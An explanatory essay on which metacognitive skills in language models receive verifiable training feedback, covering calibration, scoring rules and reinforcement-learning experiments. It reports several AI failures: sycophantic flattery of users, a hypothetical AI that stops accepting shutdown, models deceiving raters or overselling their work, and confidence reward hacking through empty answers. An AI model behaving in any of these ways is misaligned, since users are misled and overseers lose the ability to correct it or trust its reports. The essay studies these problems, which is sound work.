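# Which metacognitive skills receive verifiable training feedback

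## What skills make up wise reasoning, and what counts as verifiable feedback?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student who notices halfway through an exam answer that she has misread the question is monitoring, and when she starts again she is exercising control. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) count judgements of uncertainty, performance and progress as monitoring, and planning, choice of strategy and shifts of effort as control. They found no agreed definition of metacognition for LLMs, and many papers use the word for any model that reviews and revises its own output.

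Psychologists who study wisdom treat metacognitive skills as central to it. A wise person knows the limits of her knowledge, asks the right colleague, and imagines how a plan might fail. People already turn to AI systems for advice that calls for these skills. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). But developers improve language models in large part by scoring their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well, so training each skill requires a way to tell whether the model used it well. This is easy for long division, but it's much less obvious how to score a model on deferring to a colleague or weighing one sibling's claim against another's.

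### The six skills

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) name six metacognitive skills and explain how they fit together. They begin with the problems that call for wisdom, and label these problems intractable because no calculation will solve them. The values at stake may share no common scale. It may be impossible to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. The situation may lie far outside anyone's experience, or finding the best option may take more computation than is feasible.

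Three fictional examples illustrate this. Willa's children are fighting over money, and she tells them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more than she does about a patient's history. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused it.

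An object-level strategy yields a candidate answer to the problem itself. It may be a rule of thumb ("prioritize family relationships"), a story about how the situation arose and where it is heading, or a formal procedure such as the risk-scoring algorithms that Daphne consults. People have many of these strategies, and the strategies conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice in some situations. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones. They use them to find the inputs that an object-level strategy needs, as when Ron checks whether he has the facts for his scenarios. They also use them to resolve conflicts, as when Daphne decides whether to trust her own judgement or a better-informed expert, and to check whether the result makes sense, as Willa would if she doubted her usual advice because one child was taking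 advantage of the other.

Johnson and colleagues' six metacognitive skills are:

- intellectual humility: awareness of what one does and does not know;
- scenario flexibility: considering the different ways a situation could unfold;
- context adaptability: identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others;
- epistemic deference: willingness to adopt another's judgement because the other is more likely to be right, which is different from obeying someone with authority;
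- perspective seeking: drawing on several points of view;
- viewpoint balancing: recognising conflicting interests and integrating them.

Daphne's decision involves four of these skills. She recognises that she doesn't understand her patient's symptoms, which is intellectual humility. She calls on her colleague, which is perspective seeking. She then considers whether this patient is unusual enough to make her colleague's knowledge less relevant, which is context adaptability. Finally, she adopts her colleague's view, which is epistemic deference. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. She might notice her ignorance but call the wrong person, or call the right person but defer to him on a case where his knowledge doesn't apply. The patient's recovery would be evidence about all four steps together, so it would take many patients to find out which step was weak.

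The list is one proposal among several. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult life matters. The MORE Model focuses on the psychological resources people use to cope with life's challenges, and Balance Theory focuses on using one's skills for the common good. Johnson and colleagues see these accounts converging on a metacognitive core, but they grant that wisdom involves more than that core, since most models also include concern for others. Without that concern, a person could be skilled at seeking other people's perspectives and use the skill to con them.

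### Clear standards and competing viewpoints

Some metacognition serves tasks with a clear standard of accuracy, such as monitoring one's memory or checking a chain of reasoning. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this from perspectival metacognition, the skills a person uses to coordinate several partly incompatible viewpoints, including her own. They place all six skills in the perspectival group and describe its aim as clarity about a situation, with no single correct answer to find.

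Read strictly, that would rule out verifiable feedback, since a skill that never has a right answer can't be graded against one. But a single skill seems to cover both questions that have a right answer and questions that don't. Intellectual humility, for example, includes a doctor's doubt about a diagnosis, which a scan may show to be justified, and a mother's doubt about whether she is being fair to both children, for which there is no such test. Daphne's deference could also be checked against a fact, since her colleague was either right or wrong about the patient.

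The same split appears in how metacognition is measured. Most existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for machine metacognition concern calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Johnson and colleagues call this narrower domain "much more tractable" than the perspectival skills. Its methods are well developed, work even with nonhuman animals, and can separate how well a subject performs a task from how well it judges its own performance. But calibration tests mostly use well-defined laboratory tasks in one domain at a time. In their view, an evaluation of wisdom has to supply the rich context of a real situation and judge the reasoning as well as the outcome.

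### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities determined by its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it writes one or, usually, several answers to a prompt. A scoring process gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The reward is the only information the algorithm has about what the developers wanted.

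In symbols, as *Tulu 3* (2024) gives it, training searches for the model $\pi_\theta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, v(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right] \right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $v$ the reward. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Apart from this penalty, what the model learns depends on where $v$ comes from.

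In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward $v$. *Tulu 3* kept the formula but replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether the answer is correct, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists the domains where such checks exist: mathematics, code (by running tests), formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner.

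Verifiable feedback is a training signal that comes from a comparison with ground truth, meaning a fact independent of the grader's opinion. Judge-based reward comes from the opinion of a person or a model. It includes RLHF and a newer method for open-ended tasks, in which developers write a rubric of explicit criteria, an LLM judges the answer on each, and a program combines the marks into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that the drawback of rubrics is that they depend strongly on the quality of the "verifier", meaning the judging model. Calling the judging model a verifier is common but a little misleading. A rubric makes an opinion more explicit and probably more consistent. Some of its criteria may be close to matters of fact ("the reply mentions the brother's position"), but whether "the reply weighs both positions fairly" is still a matter of opinion.

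According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, a checking program returns the same score every time, instantly and almost free, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the model in training can find. The guide recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy expects progress on tasks that can't be made verifiable to depend on imitation or on skills generalising from verifiable tasks.

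### Four tests of feedback

How trainable a skill is by reward depends on more than whether a right answer exists. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and breaks verifiability into five conditions: objective truth, speed of checking, the possibility of checking many answers at once, low noise, and a reward that ranks answers by degree. With some regrouping, these lead to four questions that one can put to any skill:

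1. Does a fact settle the matter?
2. Can the trainer get at that fact?
3. How soon does the feedback arrive, and how cheaply?
4. Can the score rise without the skill?

The question about facts is stricter than Wei's version. He describes objective truth as everyone agreeing what good solutions are, but even unanimous agreement is still opinion. Access is a separate question because a fact can exist but be inaccessible. Wei gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli. Whether it benefits people in general has a true answer, but finding it would take years. Wei's ranking condition is left out because he notes that most benchmarks lack it and that averaging right-or-wrong marks over many examples makes up for it.

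A competition maths problem does well on every question but the fourth. A fact settles the answer, the trainer has the answer key, and a program can compare the two immediately at almost no cost. The fourth question is a problem because a lucky guess earns full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises spurious reasoning steps which a right-or-wrong reward would accept. In maths, the effect of lucky guesses mostly averages out over more problems. It is more serious for metacognition, because a model that knew the answer and a model that guessed it receive the same reward. Training on correct answers can therefore improve a model's mathematics without rewarding it for reporting uncertainty, unless the score also covers its stated confidence.

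Suppose one of Willa's children asks an AI system for advice about the quarrel. Some facts are relevant, such as who lent what to whom, or whether the siblings are still speaking in five years. But none of them settles how much money a good relationship with one's brother is worth, and it is disputed whether reality corrects values the way it corrects beliefs. Even the facts are hard for the trainer to get, because the system has only one party's account and the consequences unfold out of sight, over years. Nor can anyone replay the quarrel with different advice, and Karpathy's first requirement for a task that an AI is to practise is that it can be restarted.

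An advice-seeker's approval is quick and easy to collect, but it can rise without wiser reasoning. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict over eight turns of live chat with a model that was either sycophantic (it affirmed what they had done) or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make repairs. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. Those replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is close to a direct measure of the missing skill.

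The experiments had no neutral condition, because the comparison model disapproved of the user's actions. For the written dilemmas, a person counted as "in the wrong" if a crowd on the forum Reddit had said so, and Cheng and colleagues describe this kind of flattery as "hard to verify against an external ground truth". A later study with a neutral comparison, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), found no increase in blame or loss of perspective-taking among 1,099 participants after a single conversation. The harm to users' judgement is therefore in some doubt. Their preference for sycophantic systems is less doubtful, since in the same study 54.6% of 500 people who tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

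Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied policy discussions and email-writing using one model instructed to adopt different personas. When a user pressed the model to change its answers, the persona told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. Participants in user studies rated the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They rated the openly sycophantic personas no higher than the uninstructed model, which was already fairly sycophantic, so candour seems to have lowered approval more than extra flattery raised it.

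Using such ratings as the reward would push the model away from the behaviour that the accuracy test favours. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

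## Why would feedback decide whether a skill converges or drifts?

How much a chatbot flatters its users depends partly on whose approval its developer rewards, so a developer with different raters could end up with a blunter chatbot. Both chatbots should still give the same answers to sums, because those answers are checked against the same arithmetic. This contrast comes from a debate about the dangers of advanced AI, which concerns a system's overall capabilities and its alignment (how well its goals match what people want), but the debate's central argument also applies to single skills.

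### The argument that reality hits back

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky (2022) thinks that questions about the world, such as what the environment is like and which actions would have which effects, have "a single answer, or a single bucket of answers". He writes that "reality hits back" when a system has a wrong belief. The system makes wrong predictions, its training score suffers, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to fix the problem. The same happens when the system updates its beliefs in a faulty way, since that also leads to bad predictions.

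Goals need not converge, because many different sets of goals are stable, in the sense that a system which reflected on them would choose to keep them. If a system behaves as its developers want on every training case but would behave badly elsewhere, its score is perfect and training has nothing to correct. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it eventually produced humans who could reach the Moon. But humans don't aim to pass on as many genes as possible, and they invented contraception. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that they keep working in situations less like the ones in training.

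Yudkowsky also argues that human ratings can't serve as ground truth for alignment. A system can earn a high rating by doing what the rater wanted or by deceiving the rater. Raters also make systematic errors, such as favoring flattery. Collecting more ratings averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so a system that predicts the ratings perfectly has learned those errors too.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) argues that we should expect capabilities to be robust because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. He pictures good thinking as a well that systems slide into from many starting points. The goal that the thinking serves is a "free parameter" of this well, and he sees no comparable well that would pull the goal towards what the developers want.

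Soares illustrates this with a fictional AI company that trains its system to let operators shut it down and to avoid convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. Then the system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". He expects the system to keep resisting wishful thinking but stop accepting shutdown, because wishful thinking and being shut down both get in the way of almost any goal. Resisting wishful thinking is a metacognitive skill, so at least one such skill belongs with the capabilities in his example.

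The evidence for a sharp left turn is weak and comes mainly from one historical case. Soares accepts that human developers can foresee problems and adjust their methods, which natural selection could not. He also admits that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. But the narrower claim, that facts correct beliefs in a way that they don't correct goals, doesn't depend on any sudden leap, and only that claim matters for comparing metacognitive skills.

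A model can also correct itself without a trainer. Suppose a model has learned to be overconfident in chemistry. If it plans experiments, some of them will fail, and a capable model can trace the failures to its overconfidence and allow for it next time. Suppose another model has learned to side with the older child when it advises on family quarrels. The younger child may stop speaking to the family, but whether that makes the advice a failure depends on how much the model cares about the younger child. The model could notice its bias and dislike it, but it would be judging one of its values by others that came from the same training.

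### Replies to the argument

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, first found the argument plausible but came to think it was probably wrong, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Most diners can recognise a good meal that they couldn't cook. As evidence, he points to the reward models used in RLHF, which are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they help train. If judging is that easy, a system's understanding of what people want should extend well beyond what it can do. A model might recognise a fair settlement between Willa's children, for example, long before it could persuade them to accept one.

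This would not reassure Soares, who says in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence about how hard alignment is, because a system can understand a goal without adopting it. People understand what natural selection favoured, and they still eat for pleasure. Millidge's evidence concerns how easily a system learns what people want, while Soares worries about whether that knowledge will govern what the system does. They could both be right on these points, but they disagree over whether a system that acts on human judgements in training will still do so once it has new options and ideas that its trainers never considered.

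Present-day behaviour may not answer this question. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, sometimes with a model's help on long transcripts. The problem becomes hard when people can't check what a model is doing and have to rely on it behaving well for the right reasons.

Another criticism is that, whatever score a model trains on, its developers decide whether the result is good and what to fix next, and that decision is also an opinion. If they can't tell a shallow weighing of two people's interests from a careful one, they won't notice that their rubric rewards the shallow kind. The usual reply is that a training signal doesn't have to be perfect, because it strengthens some habits of thought and weakens others, and the model need not end up pursuing the signal itself. A parent who catches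 only some of a child's lies can still raise an honest child. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to give up on judge-based reward, but it gives no reason to expect that two developers with different rough signals would instil the same habit.

Mathematics more seriously challenges the idea that skills need outside feedback. For centuries, mathematicians had no software to check their proofs and relied on their own sense of whether ideas fitted together, which improved with practice. So judgement can get better without an external grader, at least in a field where a mistake eventually leads to a contradiction. It's less clear that this works for conflicts of interest. One person may think that a sibling who gave up work to nurse a parent deserves more of the inheritance, another may think that only equal shares are fair, and both may be consistent. Checking for consistency would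 rule out some bad answers but neither of these, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about goals.

### Convergence and drift in a single skill

A skill converges when separately trained systems become alike because training corrects them all against the same facts. A trait drifts when data, judges or design choices determine where it settles, with no fact to correct it against. A trait that has drifted may still be completely stable, and it may be a good one if the developer chose good judges.

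A toy model shows what the argument predicts. Let $\theta$ be the average confidence that a system states on a set of questions, and let $t$ be the share that it gets right. Let $j_i$ be the level of confidence that developer $i$'s judges like best. Suppose training minimises

$$a(\theta - t)^2 + b(\theta - j_i)^2$$

where $a$ is the weight of the facts and $b$ the weight of the judges. The minimum is at $\theta_i = (at + bj_i)/(a+b)$, so the systems of two developers differ by

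$$\theta_1 - \theta_2 = \frac{b}{a+b}\,(j_1 - j_2)$$

Suppose both systems answer 70% of the questions correctly, but one developer's judges prefer to hear 90% confidence and the other's prefer 80%. If training gives the facts nine times as much weight as the judges' preferences, the systems will state 72% and 71%. If it gives the facts no weight, they will state 90% and 80%. In the quarrel over money, there may be no $t$, which would leave only the judges' term.

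The prediction still roughly applies to real training, although real training involves far more than one number and doesn't always reach a minimum. A skill with plenty of ground truth should improve with training and become similar across developers, while a skill without it should vary with the judges and the data.

The same formula shows why agreement alone proves little. If both sets of judges prefer 90% confidence and the facts have no weight, the two systems agree exactly and are both 20 points overconfident. So a test for convergence has to check that systems become more accurate as they become more alike. A stronger test is to retrain the model with raters who have different tastes. A skill anchored by facts should hardly change, while one that has drifted should shift toward the new raters' preferences. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers may have to compare mistakes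 instead. Systems that track a fact should agree mostly where they are right. If they keep making the same mistakes, those mistakes probably have a common source.

Models may also converge in a skill only on the kinds of task where training grades it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new data. For example, two models could be equally well calibrated in mathematics, where training graded them, but differ widely in how sure they sound about the cause of a rash.

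When feedback doesn't determine a trait, the learning algorithm's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others) help decide the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful behaviour as a case study of these biases. As its title indicates, a model becomes harmful in general more easily than it becomes harmful in only one narrow area. A developer who trains a model on narrow data could therefore get a much broader trait that nobody chose.

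Some anecdotal evidence supports the prediction that systems differ more where checking is hard. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher who worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reports that the models' output on very hard tasks was often extremely misleading. Other people had told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less, but was also less competent on tasks that were vaguely specified or hard to check. These are impressions, some second-hand, and a difference in general ability might explain part of the contrast.

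### Where the prediction could go wrong

Training can reward a skill that isn't graded itself if the skill helps the system get other things right. For example, if considering alternatives helps a model solve competition problems, grading its answers against the key indirectly rewards that habit. This is an example of Soares's well, in which many tasks teach the same lesson. How much this happens in practice is an empirical question. In principle, though, an indirect reward shapes a skill only as far as the graded task needs it. Training a model to win negotiations would reward it for working out what the other side wants, but not for caring whether the other side gets it. Johnson and colleagues' worry about the con artist who is good at seeking perspectives applies here.

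Agreement between systems can also come from shared data or shared judges. Developers draw on much of the same public text, and they could hire the same rating firms or use the same model as a judge. The shared influence can be hard to spot. In an interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in mid-2026, the researcher Owain Evans discusses a model trained on harmless-looking preferences, such as a favourite soup or composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's. After training, the model began identifying as Hitler. The data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. If two developers had used it, their models might have agreed on this strange trait without any fact about the world causing the agreement.

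Finally, a skill that gets no feedback today may have had plenty in the past. On one account, much of wisdom is the stored result of long trial and error. A person can solve a problem by searching through the options on the spot or by drawing on the habits, proverbs, professional rules and traditions that came from earlier searches and failures, and a wise person is good at the second.

For example, traditional methods of preparing manioc, a South American root, draw on a community's long experience, which contains feedback that no single cook could collect. Without careful preparation, the root is slightly poisonous. Boiling appears to make it safe, and a cook who tried this shortcut would notice nothing wrong. The illness comes years later, when nobody would connect it with the recipe. A sensible person who tested the shortcut for a month would therefore drop the traditional method.

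Language models learn from an enormous record of such experience before they receive any reward. The advice to hear both sides of a quarrel is very old, and it may have lasted partly because people who ignored it made worse decisions. A model that learns it from books would benefit from ground truth that its trainers never had. Systems could therefore converge on wise behavior even in skills that score badly on all four tests of feedback.

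But the quality of inherited advice depends on how it was preserved. Sayings can last because they are true, but also because they are pleasant to repeat or convenient for people in power. Even a rule that suited a village may be useless in a hospital. Later training can undo good advice too. If a developer rewards users' approval, a model could learn to stop asking about the other person, even though that advice came from centuries of experience with quarrels.

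## How is confidence graded, and does training on the grade work?

Of the six skills, intellectual humility is the closest to being verifiable. A model can answer a factual question and add that it is 80% sure, and a program can check the answer. One check is weak evidence about whether 80% was accurate, because a model that is right 80% of the time is still wrong one time in five. A trainer therefore needs a formula that grades each answer separately but gives the best average grade, over many answers, to a model that reports its real chances of being right.

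### Scoring rules that reward honesty

The best-known formula comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 article on weather forecasting. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The Brier score is $(q-a)^2$, and lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the standard definition of a proper scoring rule: the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$ of being right. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The answer is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected penalty is

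$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so reporting any value other than $p$ worsens the model's average score.

The difference has to be squared. If the penalty were $|q-a|$, its expected value would be $p + (1-2p)q$, which falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then minimize its expected penalty by reporting 100% confidence. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit.

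The meaning of $p$ is not obvious, since an answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it. Damani and colleagues treat $p$ as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing time. In practice, $p$ is how often the model is right in cases that look alike to it.

### Why calibration is not enough

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and gives 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. A second model with the same accuracy might give 95% confidence on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also 0, but the user can tell which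 answers are more likely to be wrong.

The second model has better discrimination. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model gets 0.5, which is chance, and the second gets about 0.8. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 0.21 for the constant model and about 0.15 for the second.

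A model can also be well calibrated by accident. Damani and colleagues tested one that reported 85 to 100% confidence on nearly everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, because every model they tried got about 90% right.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

Under RLVR, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model should always guess. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, which can therefore drift in the sense of the previous section.

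Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% while confidence stayed near 100%, so ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The trained model almost always reported confidence between 90 and 100%, and its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

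How much RLVR worsens calibration seems to depend on the model. Damani and colleagues and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) together report eight comparisons of this kind on unfamiliar datasets, using models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. ECE rose by between 0.01 and 0.14 in seven of them and stayed the same in one. But the models were already overconfident before the training, with an ECE between 0.28 and 0.49.

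Human feedback is another likely source of overconfidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plainly worded answers, 0.82 to answers with expressions of certainty and −1.86 to answers with hedges. The reward model's bias was therefore mainly against hedging rather than in favour of certainty, and the human annotators' choices showed the same bias against hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached numerical confidence scores to answers and found that every reward model it tested gave higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, though to varying degrees.

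Work in the two years since those results suggests that biased raters explain at most part of the overconfidence. RLVR uses no raters, yet it still leaves models overconfident. Wang and colleagues found that in three newer open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was also concentrated at the high end among wrong answers. RLHF doesn't necessarily remove a model's ability to judge its own limits, either. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the confidence that RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

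### Adding confidence to the reward

The obvious remedy is to grade the confidence as well. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a number between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Because $a$ is either 0 or 1, this simplifies to $2aq - q^2$, with an expected value of $2pq - q^2$. An honest report, $q = p$, therefore earns $p^2$ on average. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but only $1.08 - 0.81 = 0.27$ if it states 0.9. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same formula from decisions to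 answer or abstain. In that derivation, the reward is twice the score that the stated confidence would earn over all possible thresholds for answering.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues built 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so how much the model could know varied between questions. A program marked an answer right only if it matched the key exactly. The HotpotQA test questions kept both relevant paragraphs.

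| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

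The headline fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 compares two trained models, not one model before and after training. The difference is still large, and accuracy was less than one point lower. On the six other datasets (trivia, obscure facts, maths, science and common sense), RLCR halved the untrained model's calibration error, whereas RLVR increased it. RLCR's remaining error of 0.21 means that stated confidence still differs from the actual success rate by about 21 points on average, which Damani and colleagues accept is high.

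The separate confidence model is a useful control. It read the RLVR model's finished answers and learned from the same right-or-wrong labels to predict which were correct. On HotpotQA it came close to RLCR, and on maths problems it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78, against 0.67 for plain RLCR). Much of the benefit therefore comes from having labels, which an outside observer can also use. The self-reporting model's advantage was clearest on the unfamiliar datasets.

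Prompting a model to analyze its doubts in writing improved its calibration a little, but training on the confidence grade improved it much more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. When they prompted the RLVR model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets.

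The result also holds in other models, but somewhat less strongly. Damani and colleagues did two further runs and measured ECE on HotpotQA. With OLMo-2, it was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after RLVR. The gap was smaller with Qwen3-8B, at 0.23 and 0.36. Lee and Lee reran the method on maths problems and found a larger drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% after RLCR and 56.9% after RLVR, while a Llama model scored 52.1% and 59.5%.

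In theory, training for calibration should not reduce accuracy, because the most accurate answer with an honest confidence also earns the highest reward. But this theorem describes only the best possible outcome, not how training gets there. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the parameter changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They report that their method, which separates the two objectives, keeps the accuracy of ordinary training.

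### Lower numbers or better judgement?

An overconfident model can cut its ECE by lowering every confidence score it states. That would be useful, but it doesn't require the model to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of the evidence suggests that calibration training produces a good deal of this across-the-board lowering.

Even the best RLCR result beats the constant strategy only modestly. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same 62.1% accuracy that assigned 62.1% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.235. In Lee and Lee's rerun, RLCR scored 0.28 on unfamiliar datasets, worse than the 0.25 that a model with the same accuracy would have scored by assigning 46% confidence to every answer. This comparison slightly favors the constant strategy, since a model's average accuracy on new datasets isn't known in advance. But RLCR's AUROC on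 those datasets was 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on the hard MinervaMath problems than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They trace the problem to how reinforcement learning explores: a confidence value that the model never samples gets no feedback. More exactly, if the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives that value is

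$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand tries, the push towards "30%" is tiny even when 30% is the honest report. The model then satisfies the reward on average by shuffling between a few high numbers.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The training set then includes the same number of examples for each target value. Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, CalibSFT improved both calibration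 and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same.

Damani and colleagues' model did use the full range of confidence on HotpotQA, so the bunching isn't inevitable. It may have done so because its training questions had paragraphs missing, which gave it obvious reasons for doubt. It was also trained from a base model, whereas Qwen3-8B had already had a lot of training that rewards right answers.

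### Rewards that pay for giving up

Without the correctness term in its reward, RLCR fails completely. Under a pure Brier reward, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and states that confidence earns $-p(1-p) = -0.24$ on average. A model that deliberately writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible score, and is perfectly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and trained it on the Brier reward alone, its accuracy fell to zero, its answers became empty or trivial, and its ECE was 0.00.

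Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let a right answer with stated confidence $q$ earn $f(q)$ and a wrong one earn $g(q)$. They ask for three properties:

- Interpretability: $f$ rises with $q$ and $g$ falls, so confidence pays on right answers and costs on wrong ones.
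- Proper scoring: the expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the true probability $p$.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model rises with $p$.

A pure Brier reward lacks the best-effort property, which matters because a model can always make itself less accurate. Suppose honestly reporting 30% confidence got a higher average reward than honestly reporting 60%. A model with a 60% chance of success could then deliberately spoil half its answers, truthfully report 30%, and get the higher reward.

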